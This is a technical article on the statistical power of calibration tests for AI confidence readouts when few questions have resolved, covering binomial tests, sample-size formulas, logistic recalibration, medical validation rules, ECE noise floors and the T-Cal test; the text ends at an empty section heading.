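# Statistical power of calibration tests when few questions resolve

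## What a calibration test decides

A confidence readout is any procedure that assigns a probability that an AI model's answer is correct. A calibration test compares those probabilities with the outcomes on resolved questions, those whose true answers are now known. If a readout gave 80% to a large batch of answers, roughly 80% of them should have turned out right. Someone deciding how far to rely on an AI's research claims cannot check them all, so they need to know whether the readout's probabilities are accurate. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same need in everyday use, where a system has to choose between answering a question and handing it to a human expert.

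Readouts come in three kinds. The simplest is stated confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that the model writes when prompted. The second is token probability. A language model writes in small pieces of text, called tokens, and at each step computes a probability for every possible next token. Yang and colleagues ask a model whether it can answer a question correctly, allow only "Yes" or "No", and take the probability of "Yes" as the confidence. The third is a probe, a small classifier that is often little more than a weighted sum. Its input is the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to its output. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, train such probes, without changing the model, on questions with known outcomes.

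No kind of readout is guaranteed to be trustworthy, and one that works well with one model may not work with another. Yang and colleagues found that on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the stated confidence of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, predicted success worse than random numbers between 0 and 1. The stated confidence of another open model, gpt-oss-20b, did far better than random on the same problems. Each readout therefore needs its own test. Whatever method produced the probabilities, the test requires only the probability given for each answer and whether that answer was right.

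### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

Write Y = 1 if an answer is right and Y = 0 if it is wrong. A readout is calibrated if

P(Y = 1 | readout = p) = p

for every value p that it gives. In words: among all answers that receive the probability p, the share that is right equals p. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *T-Cal*, use this condition for classifiers with two classes, and Yang and colleagues use it for the answers of language models. The difference between the stated probability and the true frequency at that probability is the calibration gap.

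Statisticians have proposed many competing definitions of calibration. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026) point out in *Hierarchies of Calibration* that many of these coincide when there are only two outcomes, so scoring answers as right or wrong avoids much of the dispute. Marginal calibration remains weaker, because it requires only that the average stated probability match the overall share of right answers. A readout that gives 0.9 to half the answers and 0.5 to the other half, when 70% are right in each half, satisfies marginal calibration but fails the definition above.

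Accuracy is the share of the model's answers that are right. A model that is right 30% of the time can have a perfectly calibrated readout, and one that is right 95% of the time can have a poorly calibrated one. Discrimination is how well the readout gives higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. It is usually measured by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin flip. Sarfati and colleagues report a case where discrimination was respectable but calibration was poor. They tested an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model on 3,020 sampled answers. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of about 0.76, but answers stated at 0.93 were right only 70% of the time, and answers stated at 0.75 only 44%.

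The opposite failure, calibration without discrimination, is easy to produce by always forecasting the base rate. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals and 100 predictions, each naming a different cardinal as the next Pope. Giving every prediction a probability of 1% is perfectly calibrated, because one prediction in 100 comes true, but it is useless for distinguishing front-runners from outsiders. Weather forecasters have long known about this problem. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, note that forecasts taken from the historical average are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness, their term for how concentrated the forecast probabilities are.

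Scoring rules reward both properties at once. With p the stated probability and y the outcome (1 or 0), the two standard ones are:

- Brier score: (p − y)², where lower is better.
- Logarithmic score: ln p if the answer is right and ln(1 − p) if it is wrong, where higher is better.

Good Judgment Open scores forecasters by the Brier rule and Metaculus by the logarithmic rule, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025). Both rules are proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. If answers are right 70% of the time, stating 0.70 gives an expected Brier score of 0.21, and stating 0.80 gives a worse score of 0.22.

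For the conclave, a readout that gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual Pope, and 0.5% to everyone else has a better Brier score than the base-rate readout, about 0.0085 against 0.0099. Paleka and colleagues nevertheless count its calibration as much worse, because one of the five predictions at 10% came true, a rate of 20%. That describes the tally correctly, but it is poor evidence about the readout. If each of the five really had a 10% chance, the tally would be one in five half the time and none in five the other half, and never 10%, because only one man can be elected. Calibration is defined by true frequencies, but anyone with a handful of resolved questions sees only a tally.

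### Questions the model has not seen answered

Questions that resolved before a model's training cutoff, the date its training data end, are unsuitable for a test because the model may remember the answers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, isolated this effect with forecasting questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a mean Brier score of 0.136 on them, and GPT-5.1 had 0.204. On questions later than both cutoffs, DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse, with 0.23 against GPT-5.1's 0.21. The comparison covers only one pair of models, but the difficulty of the questions cannot easily explain the reversal.

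Instructing a model to ignore later knowledge does not help much. When Li and colleagues told nine models to use only knowledge from before 2023, the gap in scores between old and new questions shrank by 48%.

A model that remembers how past questions resolved is right more often on them than it would be on new ones, so a readout that is overconfident about the future can look calibrated on the past. It is safer to use questions that resolve after the model's training cutoff. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, also excludes questions that were already open before the cutoff, since information bearing on the answer may have entered the training data by then. Stated cutoffs are only approximate, which is a reason to add a margin. These restrictions reduce the number of usable questions, and Li and colleagues observe that the newest models have the fewest left.

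### The test and its two errors

If a calibrated readout assigns 80% to each of 100 independent answers, the number of correct answers will vary by chance and usually won't be exactly 80. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022) explain in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* that a tester can ask whether the difference between 80 and the observed count is statistically significant.

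The null hypothesis is that the readout is calibrated. The alternative is that it has a calibration gap of a stated size. The power calculation needs this size because no test can reliably detect a gap of a hundredth of a percentage point. The tester fixes a rule in advance, for example "reject the null hypothesis if 12 or fewer of 20 answers are right". The rule can reject a calibrated readout, which is a false alarm, or fail to reject a miscalibrated one, which is a missed detection. By convention, testers keep the false alarm rate at or below 5%. Power is the chance of detecting a gap of the stated size when it exists, which equals one minus the missed-detection rate.

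Lee and colleagues stress that failing to reject the hypothesis that a model is calibrated does not mean accepting it, only that there is no significant evidence against it. They also doubt that any model trained on finite data is perfectly calibrated, so with enough questions almost every readout would fail. They advise that after a pass, one may use the model as if it were calibrated until contrary evidence turns up. That is sensible for the large image benchmarks in their experiments, but it is risky with ten questions, because contrary evidence had hardly any chance to appear.

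### Ten questions, then twenty

A readout that gives 0.80 to answers that are right 70% of the time is overconfident by 10 percentage points. Suppose that every question in the test gets 0.80, that the questions are independent, and that the tester is looking only for overconfidence and so rejects calibration only if too few answers are right.

The count K of right answers among n questions then follows the binomial distribution,

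P(K = k) = C(n, k) qᵏ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of n, and q is the true chance of a right answer. Under the null hypothesis q is 0.80, and for the miscalibrated readout q is 0.70.

With ten questions, a calibrated readout gets six or fewer right 12.1% of the time. Failing every readout with that score would cause too many false alarms, so the tester has to set the limit at five or fewer, which a calibrated readout gets 3.3% of the time. The miscalibrated readout gets five or fewer right in 15.0% of tests, so the test has 15% power and misses the fault about six times in seven.

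With twenty questions, the limit moves to 12 or fewer, the false alarm rate is 3.2%, and power rises to only 22.8%.

Judging by eye instead of using a formal test does not avoid the problem. A tester who accepts any readout with at least eight right answers out of ten will reject a calibrated readout 32% of the time and accept the miscalibrated one 38% of the time.

The low power also makes a pass weak evidence of calibration. If a tester starts at even odds between "calibrated" and "overconfident by ten points", a pass on ten questions raises the probability that the readout is calibrated from 50% to 53%, and a pass on twenty raises it to 56%. Rejections, in turn, exaggerate the overconfidence. The ten-question test rejects only when at most half the answers are right, so the apparent gap is at least 30 points when the true gap is 10. On twenty questions, the apparent gap is at least 20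 points.

A tester who also wants to catch underconfidence must split the 5% between the two ends, which reduces the power to detect overconfidence. On ten questions, no result can count as evidence of underconfidence, since a calibrated readout gets all ten right 10.7% of the time. If the tester allows 2.5% at each end, the limit for overconfidence drops to four or fewer correct answers, and the power drops to 4.7%. On twenty questions, the two-sided power is 11.4%.

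Sarfati and colleagues tested a forecasting model with a larger fault. Its stated confidence was 0.93 on answers that were right 70% of the time, a gap of 23 points. The last two rows of the table show the same one-sided calculation for this gap, with both figures treated as exact.

| Readout gives | Truly right | Questions | Reject if right answers number | False alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
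| 0.80 | 70% | 10 | 5 or fewer | 3.3% | 15.0% |
| 0.80 | 70% | 20 | 12 or fewer | 3.2% | 22.8% |
| 0.93 | 70% | 10 | 7 or fewer | 2.8% | 61.7% |
| 0.93 | 70% | 20 | 16 or fewer | 4.7% | 89.3% |

So twenty questions are enough to detect a readout that overconfident in about nine tests out of ten, if all twenty answers have the same stated confidence of 0.93. In practice, the answers in a test set have many different confidence levels, and only a few share any one value.

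## How many independent questions reveal a given gap

A test on ten or twenty questions misses most ten-point gaps. A short formula gives the number of questions that would be enough to reveal a given gap. Suppose again that every answer carries the same stated probability p, that the true frequency of right answers is q, and that the questions are independent. The share of right answers among n questions varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n) if the readout is calibrated, and around q with a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)/n) if it is miscalibrated. With more than a few dozen questions, both distributions are close to normal.

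Take an overconfident readout, so that q lies below p. The tester rejects calibration when the share of right answers falls below some limit. To hold false alarms at 5%, split evenly between the two ends, the limit has to lie 1.96 standard deviations below p. To detect the gap 80% of the time, the same limit has to lie 0.84 standard deviations above q. Both conditions hold when

p − z_a √(p(1 − p)/n) = q + z_b √(q(1 − q)/n),

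where z_a = 1.96 and z_b = 0.84. Solving for n gives

n = (z_a √(p(1 − p)) + z_b √(q(1 − q)))² / (p − q)².

The table applies the formula to answers stated at 0.80. The last column assumes the tester looks only for overconfidence, which lowers z_a to 1.64.

| Calibration gap | Truly right | Questions, two-sided test | Questions, one-sided test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 60% | 36 | 29 |
| 10 points | 70% | 137 | 109 |
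| 5 points | 75% | 528 | 419 |
| 2 points | 78% | 3,208 | 2,534 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of questions needed, because the formula divides by the gap squared. The other choices matter much less. For the ten-point gap, raising the power from 80% to 90% increases the number from about 137 to 188, and testing only for overconfidence at 80% power lowers it from 137 to about 109.

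The number of questions needed also depends on the stated confidence, because right-or-wrong outcomes vary most when the chances are even. Detecting ten points of overconfidence takes 194 questions if the answers are stated at 0.50, but only 86 if they are stated at 0.90. Underconfidence at 0.80 is somewhat easier to detect than overconfidence, requiring 108 questions if 90% of the answers are right.

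These counts are slightly too low because the normal curve only approximates the binomial distribution. An exact binomial test has to set its limit at a whole number of right answers, and with 137 questions it has about 75% power to detect the ten-point gap. It needs roughly ten more questions to reach 80%.

A bigger problem is that the count applies to only one confidence level. If 15% of the answers in a test set are stated at 0.80 confidence, collecting 137 of them takes about 900 resolved questions. Checking several levels separately also raises the chance of at least one false alarm, and a tester who compensates by lowering the false alarm rate at each level needs still more questions.

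### The smallest gap a test set can detect

When the number of resolved questions is fixed, as it often is, the same formula can be solved for the detectable gap. For answers stated at 0.80, with a two-sided test and 80% power, the smallest detectable overconfidence is about 22 points with 30 questions, 12 points with 100, 7 points with 300 and 3.6 points with 1,000. A tester with 30 resolved questions can usually detect overconfidence if answers stated at 80% are right about 58% of the time, but has little chance of detecting it if they are right 70% of the time.

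*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) applies this kind of calculation to ranking language models by accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten were too small to detect with 80% power. The paper also shows why a significant result does not mean that the test was big enough. On another benchmark, two models differed by 0.46 percentage points over 10,042 questions, which was just significant by one common test, but detecting a gap of that size reliably would have taken about twice as many questions. A true gap exactly at the significance limit produces a significant result only about half the time, and the z_b term in the formula adds the questions needed to raise that chance to the chosen power.

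The gap in the formula should be the smallest one that would change how much someone relies on the readout, and the tester should choose it before seeing any results. Using the gap from a small test that came out significant makes the required number of questions too low, because such results exaggerate the gap.

### Overconfidence across the whole range

When confidence levels are mixed, the simplest approach is to add up the stated probabilities and compare the sum with the number of right answers. This pooled comparison works well if the readout is too high everywhere, but it can fail completely if the readout is too extreme, with high probabilities that are too high and low probabilities that are too low. Suppose a readout gives 0.80 to half of the answers and 0.20 to the other half, and the true frequencies of right answers are 72.5% and 27.5%. The average stated probability is 0.50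 and half of all answers are right, so the pooled comparison would not reveal the gap with any number of questions.

Logistic recalibration, a method that goes back to the statistician David Cox, handles both kinds of fault with two numbers. It works with log-odds. The odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p), so 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1, and logit(p) is the natural logarithm of the odds. It is 0 at p = 0.5, 1.39 at p = 0.8 and −1.39 at p = 0.2. The method assumes that the true frequencies follow a straight line on this scale:

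logit P(Y = 1) = a + b · logit(p).

A calibrated readout has an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. The stated probabilities are too extreme if b is below 1 and too close to 0.5 if b is above 1. A negative a means that they are too high throughout the range. The tester estimates a and b by ordinary logistic regression of the outcomes on the log-odds of the stated probabilities.

The middle column below shows what a slope of 0.7 does to a readout whose intercept is 0.

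| Stated confidence | True frequency if b = 0.7 | Information about b per question |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50.0% | 0 |
| 0.60 | 57.0% | 0.039 |
| 0.70 | 64.4% | 0.151 |
| 0.80 | 72.5% | 0.307 |
| 0.90 | 82.3% | 0.435 |
| 0.95 | 88.7% | 0.412 |
| 0.99 | 96.1% | 0.209 |

The last column measures how much one question contributes to the estimate of b. When b moves slightly away from 1, the true frequency at p moves by p(1 − p)·logit(p) for each unit of change in b. A single outcome varies around its expected value with variance p(1 − p). Squaring the movement and dividing by this variance gives

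information = p(1 − p) · logit(p)²,

which statisticians call the Fisher information. It is zero at 0.5, because with an intercept of 0 an answer stated at 50% is right half the time whatever the slope. It peaks near 0.92 and then declines, since answers stated at 0.99 are almost always right under any plausible slope. Confidences below 0.5 mirror those above, so 0.20 is as informative as 0.80. One question at 0.90 contributes as much as eleven questions at 0.60.

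For a two-sided test with 80% power, the number of questions is approximately

n = (z_a + z_b)² / ((1 − b)² × average information per question),

and (z_a + z_b)² is 7.85. If the confidences are 0.8 and 0.2, detecting a slope of 0.7 takes 7.85/(0.09 × 0.307), or about 280 questions. If they are 0.6 and 0.4, it takes about 2,200. The readout has the same slope in both cases, but at 0.6 the slope produces a gap of only three points.

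The formula assumes that b is close to 1, so it slightly overstates the count for a slope as low as 0.7. The two-level example allows a direct check, because counting a wrong answer as a success turns each question stated at 0.2 into one stated at 0.8. The single-level formula then applies, and it gives about 240 questions instead of 280, and about 2,180 instead of 2,200 for the confidences nearer to 0.5.

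### Telling the slope from the intercept

The calculation so far assumed that the tester knows the intercept is 0, but normally the tester has to estimate it from the data too. The intercept is the height of the line at a stated confidence of 0.5, where the log-odds are zero. If the stated confidences lie on both sides of 0.5, the data constrain the line's height there. If they all lie above 0.5, the tester has to extrapolate, and a slightly flatter line with a higher intercept fits the outcomes almost as well as a steeper line with a lower one.

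For the forecasting model that Sarfati and colleagues tested, a log-odds line through the results at stated confidences of 0.93 (70% right) and 0.75 (44% right) has a slope of about 0.73 and an intercept of about −1.04. If this line is accurate, the stated confidences are both too extreme and much too high overall. It also implies that answers stated at 0.5 would be right only 26% of the time, but that figure is extrapolated from the two higher confidences.

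Pavlou, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models*, give the variance of the estimated slope when the intercept is unknown. Write η for the log-odds of a stated probability, W for p(1 − p), and E for the average over the questions. Then

Var(b) = (1/n) · E(W) / (E(W)·E(Wη²) − E(Wη)²).

The subtracted term raises the variance because the intercept is unknown and must also be estimated. The term is zero when the confidences are symmetric around 0.5. When all the confidences are equal, it cancels the rest of the denominator and the variance becomes infinite, because one point does not determine a line. The next table gives the number of questions needed to detect a slope of 0.7, calculated from this variance.

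| Stated confidences (equal shares) | Intercept known to be 0 | Intercept unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 284 | 284 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 2,210 | 2,210 |
| 0.8 and 0.6 | 503 | 1,890 |
| 0.8 only | 284 | no number is enough |

With confidences of 0.8 and 0.6, a readout with a slope of 0.7 and an intercept of 0 produces true frequencies of 72.5% and 57.0%. A readout with a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.3 produces 74.8% and 52.6%. Although the faults are different, the frequencies differ by only about two and four points.

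A tester who only wants to know whether the readout is miscalibrated can use far fewer questions by testing a = 0 and b = 1 together. For the mixture of 0.8 and 0.6, the joint test needs about 620 questions to detect the slope of 0.7, compared with 1,890 for a test of the slope alone. After a rejection, however, the tester doesn't know whether to stretch, shrink or shift the probabilities.

A real readout's confidences take many values, and how widely they spread depends on discrimination. If a calibrated readout has a low AUROC, its confidences must lie close to the overall share of right answers. Pavlou and colleagues use this link in a shortcut that needs only the AUROC and that overall share. It assumes that the log-odds of right and of wrong answers follow two normal curves of equal width. If half of the answers are right and the readout is close to calibrated, the shortcut gives a requirement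 of about 520 questions to detect a slope of 0.7 when the AUROC is 0.76, and about 1,530 when it is 0.64. The real requirement may be somewhat higher, because the shortcut understated the standard error of the slope in their simulations, though by no more than 10% for AUROCs up to 0.8 when the log-odds of all cases together followed a normal curve.

### Sample-size rules from medical prediction

Medical statisticians face the same problem when they test a risk model, a formula that gives each patient's probability of some event, on new patients. They usually base their sample-size rules on the numbers of events and non-events instead of the number of patients. For a confidence readout, these correspond to right and wrong answers, and the rarer kind sets the limit. This is again because of the factor p(1 − p), which is nearly equal to p when events are rare. The information about the intercept,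 summed over all patients, is then close to the expected number of events. A model that answers 90% of its questions correctly needs about 1,000 questions to produce 100 wrong answers.

The best-known rule comes from *Substantial effective sample sizes were required for external validation studies* (Vergouwe, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2005), which suggested at least 100 events and 100 non-events. A thesis version, *Sample size considerations for external validation studies of prediction models*, describes the simulations. They used a model built on 544 men treated for testicular cancer, which predicted whether lymph nodes left after chemotherapy contained only benign tissue. The researchers drew artificial validation samples of 100, 200 and 500 patients from these data and generated outcomes from altered versions of the model, so that the original model was wrong by a known amount. They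 then counted how often each test detected the error.

| Fault in the model | Patients for 80% power | Events among them |
|---|---|---|
| Odds twice too high | 99 | 34 |
| Odds 1.5 times too high | 281 | 107 |
| Slope 0.6 | 221 | 99 |
| Slope 0.8 | 882 | 397 |

The rule of 100 and 100 is therefore adequate for serious faults. With a slope of 0.6, answers given 80% confidence are right 70% of the time, which is the ten-point gap that took 137 questions to detect at a single level. With a slope of 0.8, they are right 75% of the time, and detecting that gap takes about four times the sample the rule calls for. Vergouwe and colleagues warned that specific hypotheses might need far larger samples. The required sample is again inversely proportional to the square of the slope's distance from 1, so for the slope of 0.7 used above, the same model would need about 390 patients.

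Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, asked instead how close estimates from a small sample come to the truth. Because they had records of more than two million British patients, they could treat the performance of six published risk models in the full data as known. They then drew 10,000 samples at each of twelve sizes, ranging from 5 to 1,000 events. They recommended using at least 100 events, and preferably 200 or more.

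Their calibration curves show that tracing the shape of a fault is much harder than measuring a single number. A calibration curve plots observed frequency against stated probability without forcing a straight line. One model, which predicts heart disease in women, overstated risk at the high end. Samples with more than 100 events revealed some of this overstatement, but even 1,000 events did not reveal its full size. For three of the six models, however, 100 events were enough for an accurate curve. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016), in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, also found flexible curves problematic in small validation sets. Later authors cite these two studies when advising at least 200 events and 200 non-events for such a curve.

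Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021) reject fixed counts in *External validation of clinical prediction models*. They simulated validation studies with different event rates and different spreads of predicted log-odds, 500 studies for each combination. When the log-odds had a standard deviation of only 0.2, the 95% confidence interval for the slope was more than 1 wide even with about 500 events. An interval from 0.5 to 1.5, for example, is too wide to judge calibration. With an event rate near one half, a standard deviation of 0.2 means that nearly all predictions lie between 40% and 60%, where each question provides almost no information about the slope.

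Snell and colleagues then used a real model for deep vein thrombosis, whose predictions have a much wider spread. The interval for the slope was on average 0.46 wide with 100 events and 0.33 with 200. Narrowing it to 0.2 required 2,430 patients, of whom 531 had the event.

Riley, Debray and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model*, replaced most of the simulation with formulas. The tester chooses how wide a confidence interval is acceptable for each measure, computes the sample size for each, and takes the largest. For the ratio of observed to expected events, the formula is

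N = (1 − φ) / (φ · SE²),

where φ is the overall share of events and SE is the target standard error of the logarithm of the ratio. If φ is 0.5 and the interval should run from about 0.9 to 1.1, N is 385. For a confidence readout, this amounts to measuring the overall share of right answers to within five percentage points. The slope usually demands more. For a model of heart valve failure, an event that strikes 1.8% of patients, it pushed the total to 9,835 patients with 177 events.

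The updated guide *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) works through a model that predicts whether hospital patients with covid-19 will deteriorate. Estimating the calibration slope with an interval 0.3 wide requires 949 patients with 408 events, and an interval 0.2 wide requires 2,137 patients. The guide also simulates 100 validation studies of a perfectly calibrated model and overlays their calibration curves. In studies of 100 patients, the observed frequency at a stated probability of 0.9 ranged from about 0.6 to 1. With 949 patients, the curves differed by 5 to 15 percentage points over most of the range. Under the old rules, the spread was 20 to 25 points with 100 events and 15 to 20 points with 200. Someone looking at a single curve from a study of that size could easily mistake noise for a serious fault in the model.

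Applied studies now use precision targets too. In *Predicting hypotension, syncope, and fracture risk in patients indicated for antihypertensive treatment*, validating a syncope model required about 8,000 people and at least 400 events to get an interval 0.2 wide for the slope.

Planning for precision and planning for power gave similar sample sizes for two models with similar event rates and fairly similar discrimination. A 95% interval that is 0.3 wide implies a standard error of 0.0765. A two-sided test has 80% power to detect a departure of 2.8 standard errors, so the covid-19 study, with 949 patients, could detect a slope of about 0.79. The testicular cancer study needed 882 patients to detect a slope of 0.8.

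Pavlou and colleagues consider precision the better aim for most validation studies, and it also has an advantage for small samples. A test on 30 questions may show only "no significant gap", but an interval from the same questions shows how large the gap could still be. Judging whether a gap of that size is small enough to rely on the readout requires a margin of tolerance, which an equivalence test makes explicit.

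The medical figures also apply to confidence readouts because the calculation uses only a stated probability and a yes-or-no outcome. However, the figures assume that each patient is an independent case. Research questions often share a cause and resolve together, so more of them are needed to reveal the same gap.

Riley and colleagues point out that the slope and intercept can both look perfect while the readout is wrong in particular ranges, and they regard the two numbers as the bare minimum for judging calibration. A test that makes no assumption about the shape of the fault can detect such errors but needs more data. In the testicular cancer simulations, with 100 patients and odds twice as high as they should be, the joint test of slope and intercept detected the fault 71% of the time. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which sorts the predictions into ten groups and compares observed with expected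 events in each, detected it 38% of the time.

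## Detecting miscalibration of unknown shape

A readout's errors may not follow the straight line that a test of slope and intercept assumes. One readout might be accurate up to 0.8 and far too high above that, while another might be too high at 0.6 and too low at 0.9. A tester who doesn't know the shape of the miscalibration has to look for gaps between confidence and accuracy at every confidence level, and only some of the questions fall at each level.

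### Expected calibration error and its noise floor

The usual approach is to sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and look for a gap in each bin. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average absolute gap, with each bin weighted by its number of answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |ȳ_b − p̄_b|.

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, ȳ_b is the share of them that are right, and p̄_b is their average stated probability.

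Because of the absolute value, chance differences in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling, so even a perfectly calibrated readout gets an ECE above zero. Its average ECE is the noise floor, which a short calculation gives. In a bin with n_b answers, the difference between ȳ_b and p̄_b has a standard deviation of about √(p(1 − p)/n_b). A normal variable with mean zero has an average absolute value of √(2/π), or about 0.80, standard deviations. If the confidences are spread evenly from 0 to 1 over B bins, each bin holds n/B answers, and √(p(1 − p)) averages π/8, or about 0.39. Multiplying these gives

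noise floor ≈ 0.31 · √(B/n).

| Questions | 5 bins | 10 bins | 15 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 300 | 0.040 | 0.057 | 0.070 |
| 1,000 | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.038 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.012 |

A perfectly calibrated readout would typically get an ECE of about 0.10 on 100 questions. An exact binomial calculation gives an average of 0.104 when ten questions sit at the midpoint of each of ten bins. This average is lower if most confidences lie near 0 or 1, where outcomes vary less. To find it for a particular readout, a tester can keep the stated probabilities, simulate each answer as correct with its stated probability, and average the ECE over many simulations.

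More questions do not help if the tester adds bins at the same pace. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues prove this for a version of ECE that weights bins by their width. As long as the number of answers per bin stays bounded, the average error of a calibrated readout stays above some fixed positive value, however large the sample. In the extreme case, where every answer has its own bin, ECE becomes the average of |y − p|, which is one third for a calibrated readout with evenly spread confidences.

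ECE can still serve as a test statistic if the tester compares it with its distribution under calibration instead of with zero. In the example with ten questions at each midpoint, a calibrated readout gets an ECE of 0.15 or more 4.7% of the time, so 0.15 is a suitable cutoff. If the readout is ten points too high in every bin above 0.5 and ten points too low in every bin below it, its ECE averages 0.141, and the test detects the fault about 43% of the time. A test aimed at this fault detects it about 63% of the time on the same 100 questions. It counts wrong answers as successes in the bins below 0.5, so that all the gaps have the same sign, and then compares total successes with the number expected under calibration.

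### The choice of bins

Two acceptable choices of bins can give different ECEs for the same answers. Suppose a readout gives 0.78 to ten answers, six of which are right, and 0.82 to ten more, all of which are right. With a bin boundary at 0.80, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 18 points in each bin, so the ECE is 0.18. With one bin from 0.75 to 0.85, the average confidence is 0.80 and 16 of 20 answers are right, so the ECE is zero.

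The choice of bins still matters with a thousand questions. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues computed calibration errors for an image classifier on five individual classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with about 1,300 images per class. In all five, the error varied enormously with the number of bins. It became fairly stable only when they pooled all 1.28 million images. They warn that the freedom to choose bins lets an analyst fudge the result, deliberately or not.

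Significance tests based on bins have the same weakness. The best known is the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which adds up the squared difference in each bin, divided by its variance:

C = Σ (o_b − e_b)² / (n_b · p̄_b · (1 − p̄_b)),

where o_b is the number of right answers in the bin and e_b is the sum of the stated probabilities. If the readout is calibrated and nobody used these questions to fit it, C approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per bin. Henzi, Puke and Dimitriadis (2023), in *A Safe Hosmer-Lemeshow Test*, applied it to predictions of credit card defaults in Taiwan. For a single prediction method, different but natural choices of bins gave p-values from 0 to 0.91, which range from overwhelming evidence of miscalibration to none at all.

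A fault's signal in C grows in proportion to the number of questions. To reach 80% power with a 5% false alarm rate, a test for one known fault needs a signal of 7.85, the constant in the formula for the slope. Each extra bin adds a degree of freedom to the chi-squared distribution, which makes C larger and more variable by chance alone. The test then needs a stronger signal, and therefore more questions.

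| Test | Degrees of freedom | Signal needed | Questions, relative to a test aimed at the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed at one known fault | 1 | 7.85 | 1 |
| Slope and intercept together | 2 | 9.63 | 1.2 |
| Five bins | 5 | 12.8 | 1.6 |
| Ten bins | 10 | 16.2 | 2.1 |

A fault that a targeted test can detect with 137 questions therefore takes about 280 with ten bins. This assumes that the gap is about the same throughout each bin, since gaps in opposite directions within a bin cancel. It also assumes that each bin is expected to contain several right and several wrong answers. Thirty questions in ten bins can't meet this second condition, so the tester should get the limit from simulated outcomes instead of the chi-squared table.

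Henzi and colleagues propose a version without bins. It fits a curve to one part of the data, requiring only that the frequency of right answers never falls as confidence rises, and then uses the other part to check whether this curve predicts the outcomes better than the stated probabilities do. The result does not depend on arbitrary bin boundaries, but in their simulations, which used at least 1,024 validation cases, the test had less power than the Hosmer–Lemeshow test. They do not regard the lower power as a problem, because people often run such tests on vast data sets, but it is a serious drawback when few questions have resolved.

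### How T-Cal works

T-Cal, the test developed by Lee and colleagues, removes the noise floor from the statistic and searches over bin widths. It starts from a squared version of ECE. For answers scored as right or wrong, and up to a constant factor, this plug-in estimator is

T = Σ (n_b / n) · (average of y − p in bin b)².

Like ECE, it is positive on average for a calibrated readout, and can even be higher than for a miscalibrated one. Suppose a bin holds five answers stated at 0.80. If the readout is calibrated, the squared difference between 0.80 and the fraction correct averages 0.8 × 0.2 / 5 = 0.032. If 90% of such answers are right, the gap adds 0.01, but the outcomes vary less, so the average is 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.1 / 5 = 0.028. Lee and colleagues construct a case where this happens across a whole data set and confirm it in simulations with 10,000 data points. Their readout is also underconfident.

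The remedy is to subtract from each bin's squared average an estimate of its noise, which is the sum of the individual squared differences divided by n_b². Writing d for y − p, the bin's contribution becomes

(n_b / n) · [(Σ d)² − Σ d²] / n_b².

This works because, when the square is expanded, the terms that multiply a question's d by itself drop out, leaving only products of d for two different questions in the same bin. If the readout is calibrated and the questions are independent, each product averages zero. If the readout is overconfident in that range, the values of d are negative on average, so their products are positive on average. A bin with a single answer contributes nothing, which is right because one outcome isn't enough to distinguish a gap from chance.

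For example, if six of ten answers stated at 0.80 are right, the squared average is 0.040, and subtracting the correction of 0.028 leaves 0.012. If eight are right, the result is −0.016. Negative values are normal because the statistic averages zero for a calibrated readout.

The right number of bins depends on how quickly the calibration gap can change with confidence. If the gap at 0.80 must be close to the gap at 0.82, wide bins lose little. Lee and colleagues describe this with a smoothness parameter s, where higher values mean smoother curves. At s = 1, the gap can change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in confidence (a Lipschitz condition). For right-or-wrong outcomes, the best number of bins grows as n^(2/(4s + 1)), where n is the number of questions. If the constant factor is taken as 1, s = 1 gives about 6 bins for 100 questions, 15 for 1,000 and 39 for 10,000.

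Since s is unknown in practice, the adaptive version of T-Cal runs the test with 2, 4, 8 and so on bins, and rejects calibration if any of these tests does. To keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%, it divides the 5% equally among them. On 100 questions it runs about a dozen tests, each with a false alarm rate of only 0.4%. Lee and colleagues show that running these extra tests sacrifices little power in large samples, but on a small set such strict limits reduce power noticeably.

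The theory gives limits for the individual tests, but they can be too conservative. Lee and colleagues recommend consistency resampling instead. The tester draws stated probabilities from the data, generates outcomes that are right with exactly those probabilities, and computes the statistic, repeating all three steps thousands of times. This is close to the procedure described above for finding the noise floor.

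### Why some faults are undetectable

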